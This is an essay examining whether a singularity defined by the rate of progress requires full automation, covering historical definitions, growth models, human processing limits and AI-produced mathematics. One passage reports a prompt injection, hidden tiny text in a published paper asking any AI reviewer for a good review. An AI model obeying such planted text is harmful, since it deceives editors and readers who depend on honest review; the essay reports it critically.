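# Whether the singularity requires full automation, and what rates of progress would count as one

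## What the singularity has been taken to mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology advances so fast, or goes so far beyond human control, that life afterwards has little in common with life before. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Mathematicians, inventors, novelists and economists have since used the word for several different things: the arrival of minds more intelligent than any person, a loop in which machines design better machines, a date at which a growth formula goes to infinity, and a pace of discovery that people cannot keep up with.

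On the rate definition, a singularity begins when progress is faster than humanity can collectively process. Machines are not part of this definition, but some people add that progress could only get that fast through full automation, meaning that machines do every task that progress needs, including choosing the goals and checking the results. Whether this follows depends a good deal on how the singularity is defined, and the older definitions differ.

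### The word from 1958 to 2005

Accounts of the singularity usually start with a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled it in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary for the American Mathematical Society. They had been discussing the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

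Later writers have mostly relied on that one second-hand sentence. Ulam (1957) told Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. The sentence gives no formula or date and does not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, as 1/x does at x = 0, and an "essential" singularity is one near which the function settles towards no value, finite or infinite. Ulam did not record whether von Neumann meant anything so exact. According to Ulam, von Neumann regretted in one of his last articles that no single brain could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of a third of pure mathematics. So von Neumann had already noticed a limit on how much one mind could absorb, though not on how much mathematicians could absorb as a body.

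In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same. Good called this accelerating loop of AI improving AI an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

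Good's loop starts from a machine that can already do all intellectual work, so he assumes full automation of thinking. He did not ask what happens when machines do nine tenths of the work. His argument also leaves open how fast the loop runs. If a machine designs better than people, the next machine will be better, but it could be better by a little or a lot, and each further improvement could be easier or harder to find than the one before.

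*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, popularized the modern use of the word. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used it to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He expected this within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy that it would change the pace of everything. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster again would outpace people roughly as people outpace animals, and they might well create still more intelligent minds on an even shorter time scale.

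Vinge read Ulam's sentence to mean that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge himself, the essence of the Singularity was superhuman intelligence, without which, he wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He cited the biologist Gunther Stent here, and again when describing a world in which the Singularity fails to arrive. In that world, hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because nobody manages to automate the design work behind further improvements. People have very powerful machines, but no superhuman intelligence emerges. The period would look like a golden age, even though progress would have ended.

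So Vinge saw a flood of results that nobody can take in as what people would get instead of a singularity, whereas the rate definition counts the flood itself as the singularity. Superhuman intelligence and such a flood can each occur without the other. A superhuman mind might work on a few hard problems and publish little, and a very large number of unremarkable machines might produce more sound results than anyone could take in.

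Vinge also did not require full automation. Only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence was a computer that thinks unaided. In the other three, people, augmented or not, still do the work: large networks together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building superhuman intelligence from scratch.

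The inventor Ray Kurzweil emphasized the speed of change. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he described a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep impact, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Growth rates would still be "finite but so extreme" that they would seem like a break in history to biological people who had not enhanced themselves. In his questions and answers on the book, Kurzweil placed the Singularity at the point where machine intelligence, redesigning itself in ever quicker cycles, drives technical progress too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow.

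This is effectively a rate definition, but the word "unenhanced" is an important qualification, because Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines and keep up. In a later book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he repeated that rates of change will not become infinite. He wrote that the metaphor stands for our inability to comprehend the shift with our present intelligence, and that we will enhance our minds quickly enough to adapt. If he is right, the people who live through the singularity could keep up with a pace that would overwhelm people today.

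Kurzweil's date of 2045 fits the definition oddly. He estimated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote, but that compares computing power, not the pace of change. For the pace of change, he estimated that the rate of "paradigm shift", the replacement of one fundamental technical approach with another, doubles every decade. At that rate, the pace in 2045 would be about 23 times the pace in 2000. That is fast, but it gives no particular reason to expect people to lose track at that point.

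### Kelly's objection and Kurzweil's reply

The technology writer Kevin Kelly disputed the idea that the singularity can be dated, calling it a mirage that moves along with us. *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay from his online book The Technium, points out that exponential growth has no special moment, because it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Plotted on ordinary axes, it seems to shoot straight up at the right-hand edge. Extending the plot by ten years makes that steep section look gentle and produces a new one at the new edge. Kelly wrote that someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

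Part of his evidence was a chart by Kurzweil on which the major events of biological and technological history fall along a straight line, happening closer together towards the present. The chart stopped about thirty years before it was made. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line to the present, which put the singularity at that moment.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension invalid, and he was right. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, and the time axis counts years before the present, so it can approach "now" but never reach it. A straight line extended along such an axis will always seem to show progress accelerating without limit at "now", whatever the data. Kelly had made much the same point about such graphs. Kurzweil also agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a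 discrete event. He said his metaphor had always been the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which it is hard to see from outside, and not a point of infinity.

He still maintained that smooth growth can reach a point at which it starts to matter. His example was the Internet. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, then 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The curve looked the same on a logarithmic plot, but the consequences were far larger.

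The example works, though not quite as a defence of the curve, because the size of society determines when the growth matters. Ten million nodes mattered more than ten thousand because the number of people and firms in the world is limited, and a network of ten million reaches a noticeable share of them. The same is true of what Kurzweil had called the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. An exponential has no knee of its own, so the location of the knee depends on who is noticing the trend.

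Kelly also argued that people inside a great transition cannot perceive it, a point Kurzweil did not really answer. Language must have been such a transition, and the people who acquired it would have felt only continuity. Kelly expected the next hundred years to seem ordinary to those living through them, with the break visible only in retrospect. If he is right, nobody will feel a threshold go by, and a singularity defined by its rate of progress would have to be found by measuring how much new knowledge appears against how much people manage to use.

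### The rate definition in its barest form

In February 2026, readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued over Kelly's essay. A commenter posting as sempron64 thought Kelly had overlooked that, at a certain rate of progress, humanity can no longer process the progress even collectively, and that for humanity's purposes this rate is equivalent to an infinite one. The commenter called the slope "1/epsilon". Mathematicians use epsilon for a very small positive number, so 1/epsilon is very large but finite. In the commenter's view, reaching that slope requires full automation and progress that people do not drive.

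This is a forum comment of a few sentences, with no data and no argument for the step about automation. Its value is that it states the claim clearly enough to take apart. It also names the ways in which things could turn out otherwise:

- progress hits a hard wall and bends into an S-curve, growth that starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling;
- progress reaches a maximum rate and stays there, which makes it linear;
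- the growth of population and of human capability bounds the rate of progress, which gives a much slower exponential;
- a dark age comes, and progress turns negative.

The commenter did not claim to know which of these will happen, or whether the singularity will.

The word "equivalent" may be too strong. People's *processing capacity* is the amount of new knowledge per year that they can together check, understand, teach and act on. If new knowledge arrives at three times that capacity for a year, two years' worth of work is left undone, and people can catch up if the flow then falls below that capacity. They could never catch up after a year of infinite progress. Ten and a thousand times human capacity may feel alike to someone trying to follow everything, but they differ greatly for most other purposes. For example, machines that can act on results without waiting for anybody to understand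 them would change the world more at the higher rate.

The step from fast progress to full automation also has a gap. If progress outruns what people can process, it seems to follow that people are not checking every result, and so that machines are doing much of the work. It does not follow that machines are doing all of it. People might still choose the goals, or run the few experiments that machines cannot, while most of the results go unread. That would be partial automation. Whether progress could get that fast with people still doing some of the tasks depends on how much those tasks would slow the whole, which cannot be determined from the definition alone.

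### One equation for the shapes of growth

Much of the quarrel over exponentials comes down to a single number. Let S be the stock of knowledge, and suppose that its rate of increase depends only on how large it already is:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

The left side is the slope, the amount of new knowledge per unit of time. The number β measures diminishing returns. The larger it is, the harder each further advance becomes as knowledge grows. The unit of time is chosen to make the constant in front equal to one. The equation leaves out any ceiling, separate count of researchers or loss of knowledge, but further terms can add these.

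With β = 0 the slope equals S itself, and the growth is exponential. With β = 1 the exponent is zero, the slope never changes, and the growth is linear. Above 1 the slope falls as knowledge accumulates, so growth is slower than linear. Below 0 the slope rises faster than the stock, and the result is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself climbs so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. For any β other than zero the solution from a starting stock S₀ is

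S(t) = (S₀^β + βt)^(1/β)

When β is negative, the bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = S₀^β/|β|. Because the bracket is raised to a negative power, the expression goes to infinity as the bracket approaches zero.

Doubling times show the difference more plainly. The time that S needs to double is proportional to S^β, so each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. Here are five cases, all starting from S = 1 and all growing at 2.5 per cent a year at the outset:

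| β | Kind of growth | Each doubling, against the one before | First three doublings (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | hyperbolic | half as long | 20, 10, 5 |
| 0 | exponential | equally long | 27.7, 27.7, 27.7 |
| 0.5 | between exponential and linear | 1.4 times as long | 33, 47, 66 |
| 1 | linear | twice as long | 40, 80, 160 |
| 2 | slower than linear | four times as long | 60, 240, 960 |

In the top row, the doublings last 20, 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into 40 years. Knowledge has doubled by year 20, quadrupled by year 30 and grown eightfold by year 35. It passes a thousand times its starting level about two weeks before year 40, and at year 40 the formula gives infinity.

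Kelly's objection does not apply to this curve, because under hyperbolic growth the predicted date stays the same whenever it is calculated. An observer in year 20 sees that the next doubling will take ten years, calculates that all the remaining doublings will take twenty, and predicts year 40. An observer in year 30, when the next doubling will take five years, also predicts year 40. The mirage Kelly describes is a property of exponential growth, so his objection was fair against Kurzweil's case, which rested largely on exponentials. Whether real progress has a β below zero is a separate, empirical question.

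People often describe growth by its percentage rate, but the table shows that this can mislead when applying the rate definition. Processing capacity is an amount per year, so it should be compared with the slope, which is the amount of knowledge added per year. At β = 0.5, the percentage rate falls forever while the slope rises without limit, so knowledge would eventually arrive faster than any fixed capacity could process it, even though each advance is harder than the last. Linear progress, which the forum comment lists as an alternative to the singularity, could also qualify as one if the line were steep enough.

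S should be interpreted with caution because knowledge has no natural unit. If one researcher counts discoveries and another uses the square of that count, they will find different values of β for the same history, but with the same sign. If a third takes the logarithm of the count, exponential growth becomes a straight line. If the curve reaches infinity at year 40, it does so under all of these measures, but almost none of its other features stay the same.

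### Two types of growth explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth rates increase without bound but are finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. The hyperbolic row of the table is Type II. No value of β gives Type I, because in this equation the growth rate either rises fast enough to become infinite in finite time, stays constant or falls.

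Aghion and colleagues get a Type I explosion, in which growth accelerates forever but never becomes infinite, by assuming that machines perform every task in making goods. Output then depends only on technology and capital, and it grows at a rate of g + sA, where g is the growth rate of technology, s is the share of output that people save and A is the level of technology. Suppose that technology improves by 2 per cent a year and that saving initially adds 3 percentage points, so that output grows at 5 per cent. A doubles every 35 years, which doubles the contribution from saving, so output grows at 8 per cent after 35 years, 14 per cent after 70 years and 26 per cent after 105 years.

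Their Type II case arises when machines also take over the production of ideas. Better ideas raise output, output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. In its simplest form this is the equation above, with their parameter φ in place of −β, and it explodes only when φ is positive. They also construct a Type II explosion in which people keep some of the tasks, under particular assumptions about how readily machines can substitute for people, so even infinite output does not require full automation in every model.

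The two types are easy to confuse when the only evidence is that growth keeps speeding up. If successive doublings take 20, 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on, halving each time, they add up to 40 years, and the growth is Type II. If they take 20, 10, 6⅔, 5, 4 years and so on, with the *n*th taking 20/*n* years, they also get shorter for ever, but their sum has no limit, so there is no final date and the growth is Type I. Aghion and colleagues place Vinge under Type II and Kurzweil under Type I, but say only that each "appears" to fit, and the caution is fair. Vinge wrote of still shorter time scales and of an exponential runaway, and gave no formula that would decide between the two types. Kurzweil is easier to place, since he wrote of "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

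*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's survey of the economic literature, covers both explosions and two milder possibilities: a permanent rise in the growth rate, like the one the Industrial Revolution brought, and a fall, perhaps to below zero. Apart from the explosions, this is much the same range as in the forum comment, though the comment was about progress rather than output.

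No real quantity will become infinite, because matter and energy are limited. Natural laws also cap particular processes, as Aghion and colleagues note of the efficiency of power plants. If the formula gives an infinite value at some date, it must stop being true before then. The slope of the curve can still pass some large finite value, but the curve doesn't determine which value counts as a singularity, so that threshold has to be chosen on other grounds.

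How much the choice of threshold matters depends on the shape of the growth curve. If one person dates the singularity to when knowledge arrives a hundred times faster than at the outset, and another to when it arrives a thousand times faster, the hyperbolic curve in the table puts their dates at year 36 and roughly year 39. The exponential curve puts them at years 184 and 276, and the linear curve never reaches either threshold. So someone who expects hyperbolic growth can leave the threshold vague, but anyone who expects slower growth has to specify it. On the rate definition, they have to say how much new knowledge people can process in a year and whether that amount can grow.

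## How fast people can absorb new results

Processing a result involves several jobs, which different people do at different speeds:

- noticing that the result exists and might matter;
- checking that it is right;
- understanding why it is right and how it fits with what people already know;
- teaching it to those who did not find it;
- putting it to use;
- making rules for it, if it can do harm or upsets existing arrangements.

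A result can get through one of these steps in a day and then wait years at the next. If every result has to go through all six, the slowest step limits how many results people can absorb, and speeding up the other steps doesn't raise that limit.

### A queue with invented numbers

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a field can check 1,200 results a year and produces 2,000 in the first year, 4,000 in the second and 8,000 in the third.

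| Year | New results | Checked | Backlog at the end of the year | Wait for a result joining the queue then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 8 months |
| 2 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 3,600 | 3 years |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,200 | 10,400 | 8 years 8 months |

Output in the third year is four times what it was in the first, but the backlog is thirteen times as large. Even if output stayed at 2,000 a year, the backlog would still rise by 800 every year.

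After results are checked, people still have to understand them. If they can understand only 600 checked results a year, then after three years they have understood 1,800, another 1,800 have passed the check but are not yet understood, and 10,400 are still unchecked. If a machine had made checking instant from the start, people would still have understood only 1,800 results, and the other 12,200 correct results would be checked but not yet understood.

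People in real fields pick out what looks important and ignore most of the rest, or they check everything less carefully, rather than working through results in order of arrival. So overload may show up as unread papers and hurried reviews rather than as a visible queue.

### What one person can take in, and what a field can

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2025) estimate that a person handles about 10 bits of information a second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They calculated how many possibilities a person chooses among each second in tasks such as typing, solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded and playing video games. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. The senses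 gather roughly a billion bits a second, and almost none of it affects what the person does.

People absorb new results much more slowly than the raw rate of 10 bits a second would allow. At that rate, someone working 2,000 hours a year would get through about 14 million words, or 1,800 research papers of 8,000 words each, and nobody reads that many with understanding. A plausible limit is how much a reader has to know already before a new paper makes sense.

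The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. People can respond by training for longer, specializing more narrowly or working in teams. Jones found all three in US patent records. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, average team size grew by about 17 per cent per decade, and inventors became less likely to move between fields.

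Specialization and teamwork are signs of strain, but they also raise capacity, since a team can absorb more than any one of its members. The gain is slow, because teams growing 17 per cent per decade take about 44 years to double in size, and coordinating a larger team also takes time.

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects to see what happens to new papers as a field publishes more each year. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent received about 9 per cent of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received about 17 per cent, and the share going to the less-cited half of all papers had fallen by more than half. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also hardly changed from one year to the next,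 with few new papers displacing old ones.

Chu and Evans suggest that overwhelmed readers fall back on well-known papers, which makes it hard for new ideas to get attention. This fits an attention limit well, but the data are correlational, and a citation shows only that an author mentioned a paper. A large field might also produce fewer new ideas worth citing, either because researchers have already found the good ones or because they split the same work into more papers. If so, readers could be keeping up with new results perfectly well.

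### Does somebody always understand what people discover?

One argument for tying the singularity to machines is that progress made by people can never outpace human understanding. Someone has to think of each step of a human discovery, and that person understands it, so humanity as a whole understands everything it has discovered, however fast it makes discoveries.

Progress made by people brings some capacity to absorb the results, because every new author is also a new reader. Suppose each researcher in a field writes two papers a year and reads 200. Each paper then gets 100 readers on average, whether the field has 1,000 researchers or 100,000. Machines that write papers increase the number of papers without adding any human readers.

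But average readership is a poor guide to whether anyone can put the results together. In the field of 1,000 people, each person reads a tenth of the year's papers. If they choose at random, about ten people will read both papers in any given pair. In the field of 100,000, each person reads a thousandth of the papers, and the expected number who read both is 0.1. So nobody reads both papers in most pairs, even though each paper has about a hundred readers. Researchers read within their specialities, so two related papers will have more readers in common than this, and two papers from distant fields will have fewer.

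The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure, took many mathematicians many years and tens of thousands of pages to prove. People understood the parts of the proof, but no human had fully understood the whole, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's running column on mathematics and AI. In November 2026 a startup called Axiom Math announced that its AI had translated the entire proof into code that a computer can check, and had found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way. The errors were minor and correctable, but authors and referees had missed them, some presumably for decades.

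In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. He found issues with the first version and eventually needed more than 500 pages. Helfgott presumably understood his argument all along, but a full formal check came only in November 2026, as Quanta Magazine reports.

So somebody may have understood each step, but this covers only one of the six jobs, and only for one person. People working without machines have long produced results faster than other people check, connect or learn them.

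### Code review

Software is a good place to look for the same thing at machine speed, because companies already assign people to check changes. To change a shared program, a programmer submits the proposed changes as a pull request, which a colleague traditionally reads before they go in. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers are coping with AI-written code, reports that pull requests have outpaced human reviewing capacity across organizations. At one mid-sized company, managers ordered staff to double their throughput with AI. The review load rose to match, and AI review largely replaced human review.

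Other research cited in the same study found that AI shifted effort rather than raising productivity, because developers spent the time they saved writing code on reviewing it. If people check work as carefully as before, total output stays near what reviewers can handle. But the study warns that reviewers get tired and that reviews become shallow or stop happening, which can let unexamined code build up.

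Developers disagree about what role people should have in code review. StrongDM, a software company, tells its AI agents in writing that people must not review code. Others insist that a person should always make the final decision on whether a change goes in, or that people should review only certain kinds of risk. Under StrongDM's approach, code can go into use without any person having read it, which removes the bottleneck, so the queue model no longer applies.

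This shows that when the queue of work to check grows, people may keep requiring human review and accept the delay, or they may let results through unread. Pull requests are usually routine changes rather than discoveries, so this doesn't show knowledge growing faster than humanity can absorb it.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from a model it had not made public. According to its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot. OpenAI included many proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step, and promised to fund workshops on understanding major AI results.

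Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised fourteen more. Unchecked results can depend on each other, so an error in one can undermine others. If each result independently had an illustrative 5 per cent chance of a fatal error, a theorem that relied on ten of them would have about a 60 per cent chance that all ten were sound.

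Even identifying which results mattered took work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his speciality, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which ran to about 40 pages.

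The figures for how much has since been checked are messy:

- Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 of the 722 manuscripts as verified in Lean two days after the release, or 22 per cent.
- By late November, the repository gave a figure of about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

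One figure counts manuscripts and the other counts main results, so the difference between them does not measure progress. More than half of the main results still had no formal check after seven weeks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the work to turn out to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Mathematicians could process this volume of work. They publish something like 100,000 papers a year, and 722 manuscripts is less than 1 per cent of that. If a specialist takes a week to check a manuscript (another guess), 250 specialists could check them all in three weeks. The difficulty was that everything arrived on one day, much of it concerned hard problems that few people know well, and some of it was terribly written. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician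 tried to read the paper on a favourite problem of his and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

OpenAI has promised better writing, which would fix part of that problem. Even when mathematicians can't read every new result, they can still read the ones they most want to understand, and they got to some of the important ones fairly quickly. One October proof lowered the best known upper bound on the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices, an operation that AI systems perform constantly. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that independent mathematicians had written up the argument and extended it by late November.

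### A proof checked in a day

The clearest example of a gap between announcing a result and people absorbing it is the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model, Claude. He published a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no full proof in ordinary mathematical language. Hindustan Times wrote in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* that reviewers could need weeks to check it.

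They needed a day. On November 21 the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of formalized mathematics, certified the proof in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They gave four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
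3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the Mathlib statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

This is close to the strongest check possible. Reading the code instead would take a person about 590 days, at one line per second for eight hours a day, and they would learn very little from it.

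The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Even Alpöge acknowledged in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Sutherland, who ran the check on his own computer, told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that mathematicians have years ahead of them to study the proof and see how to apply it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already posted a draft explanation for colleagues.

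Official acceptance is the slowest step. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes the institute's rules. A solution must first appear in a qualifying publication, and then at least two years must pass and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute's president told the BBC that the rules date from a "pre-AI era", and he had not decided whether Alpöge should get the prize.

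Checking the result took a day, but understanding it will probably take years, and the prize cannot be awarded for at least two years. Alpöge chose the approach, adapting a 1969 proof of a similar statement, and Claude worked out crucial parts that he could not yet follow. Partial automation was therefore enough to produce a correct result that nobody understands. But this is only one result, and a singularity defined by the rate of progress would require a sustained flow of them.

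### Can machines raise processing capacity?

People who doubt that there is a fixed limit on how fast people can absorb new results can point to how quickly the checking of mathematics has sped up. In May 2026, a paper from Meta that claimed to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine. In early September, Anthropic announced that a group of AI agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By November, its researchers put the time for the same job at 30 hours, nearly nine times faster. If this continues, most new mathematics could come already checked.

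A formal check establishes only that the code proves the statement written in the code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge studied OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thought the code reflected a real solution. So the result was probably right, but anyone who read the paper to understand the proof in the code was learning a different argument.

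The proved statement can also be weaker than the headline suggests. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the released code proves only a weak form of existence that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes. No proof checker could have caught that, because the dispute is about how significant the theorem is. The Riemann case avoided such a dispute because experts had agreed on the statement beforehand.

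Fields outside mathematics usually have nothing like Lean. A machine can read a biology paper and give an opinion, but authors can manipulate that opinion. One published biomedical engineering paper contained an instruction, in tiny and almost invisible lettering on a graph, asking any AI reviewer for a good review. Existing checks are also letting through more citations of papers that don't exist. Retraction Watch describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers that found such citations in about one in 277 papers published in the first weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

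Formal proofs do little to help people understand a result, but AI summaries might help. Within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, groups outside OpenAI were publishing explanations that AI agents had worked out from it. Mathematicians have always learned most of what they know from somebody else's exposition, so relying on these explanations is fine in principle, as long as people can test them. A student who follows an AI's account of a proof can check it by working through an example. If people can only ask a second AI whether the first was correct, it is hard to say that they have absorbed the result.

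Machines therefore greatly increase the capacity to check proofs, and they increase the capacity to understand them by an unknown amount. In the queue example, the backlog then moves to whichever step the machines help least.

### Which sense of "process" holds up

Humanity has never processed every new result, and every large library is full of books that nobody opens. If processing means taking in every new result, then we have already passed the threshold, possibly centuries ago, and the rate definition doesn't identify anything special about the future.

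This is too strict, because most results can go unread without much harm. People only need to deal with the ones that bear on a decision. Suppose one result in twenty does. In the queue example, only 400 of the third year's 8,000 results then urgently need checking, and the field can check 1,200. It would fall behind only once output passed 24,000 a year, twenty times the level at which a backlog begins if every result has to be checked. This depends on people being able to tell which results matter before checking them, and Buzzard's thirty manuscripts suggest that sorting takes real effort.

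Reading "process" as "check" makes the opposite mistake. In mathematics, computers could certify theorems almost as fast as other computers find them, so the threshold might never be reached, even if no person learned anything from the theorems. People who worry about losing track can't have this reading in mind.

The case for saying that people have absorbed a result only when they understand it is strongest in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that mathematical research aims to extend human understanding, whereas AI laboratories mostly want to know whether a new recipe works. The Association for Human Mathematics, which rejects AI-generated mathematics, goes further and denies that OpenAI's 722 manuscripts advanced the subject at all, as The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports. But most practical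 decisions require less understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anybody found out how it works, because they knew roughly what it did and what the dangers were, which was enough to decide who should take it.

Understanding can also come too late to be of use. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) found 18,520 crashes and spikes in US share prices from 2006 to 2011 that each lasted less than a second and a half. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to notice that the king is in danger, so no trader could have understood most of these events, let alone responded, before they were over. People had written the trading programs and could work out afterwards what had happened. They could also decide in advance how to respond. After a severe crash in May 2010, US regulators had exchanges automatically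 halt trading in any share whose price moved too far in a few minutes.

The definition of a singularity should not depend on whether people steer progress successfully. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. People understood the problem, had decades to act, and mostly failed to. Such failures can happen at any pace of discovery, so they don't show whether discovery has become too fast.

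The definition that holds up best is that people have processed a result if they can learn enough about it to make an informed choice before its consequences arrive. Processing capacity is the amount of consequential new knowledge per year that people can handle in time, with whatever tools they are able to test. A wait of eight years and eight months matters a lot for a new attack on encryption, but not for a theorem that nobody will apply for fifty years. In November 2026, according to Bauschard, Google DeepMind's agents and academic cryptographers found two ways to attack an old type of encryption key more efficiently. Anyone still using those keys has to hear about the attacks and replace the keys before an attacker breaks them.

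On this reading, the threshold depends on both how many results there are and how soon they take effect, so different fields could cross it at different times. Software is likely to cross it early, because a program can be in use minutes after a machine writes it.

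## The rates proposed as thresholds

There is no agreed figure for humanity's processing capacity, so nobody can say exactly what rate of progress would exceed it. But people have proposed rates for related purposes, such as defining explosive economic growth, forecasting how far AI could speed up medicine, or deciding when an AI company should tighten its safety measures. These rates range from twice the earlier pace to more than a thousand times it, partly because people disagree and partly because they are measuring different things.

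### Growth of the world economy

Output that grows at a rate g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Doubling takes about 23 years at 3 per cent, roughly the recent growth rate of the world economy, and about 2.6 years at 30 per cent.

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calls growth in world output explosive if it exceeds 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate. This is a fixed threshold, whereas the economist William Nordhaus devised tests of whether growth is accelerating towards a singularity. At 30 per cent a year, output would multiply by almost 14 in ten years, which would take 89 years at 3 per cent.

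The economist Robin Hanson proposed a much higher rate and derived it from history. As Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* explains, he looked for sudden jumps in the growth rate and found two large ones. Growth sped up about 250-fold with agriculture and about 60-fold with the Industrial Revolution. Between jumps, the economy stays in one growth mode, with a roughly steady doubling time. Given a present doubling time of 15 years, these jumps imply that the farming economy doubled about every 900 years and the hunter-gatherer economy about every 225,000.

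The industrial economy has lasted for roughly as many doublings as the farming economy did, so if the pattern holds, another jump could come this century. Hanson estimated that after a jump of the same size as the earlier two, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and might grow a millionfold within two more years.

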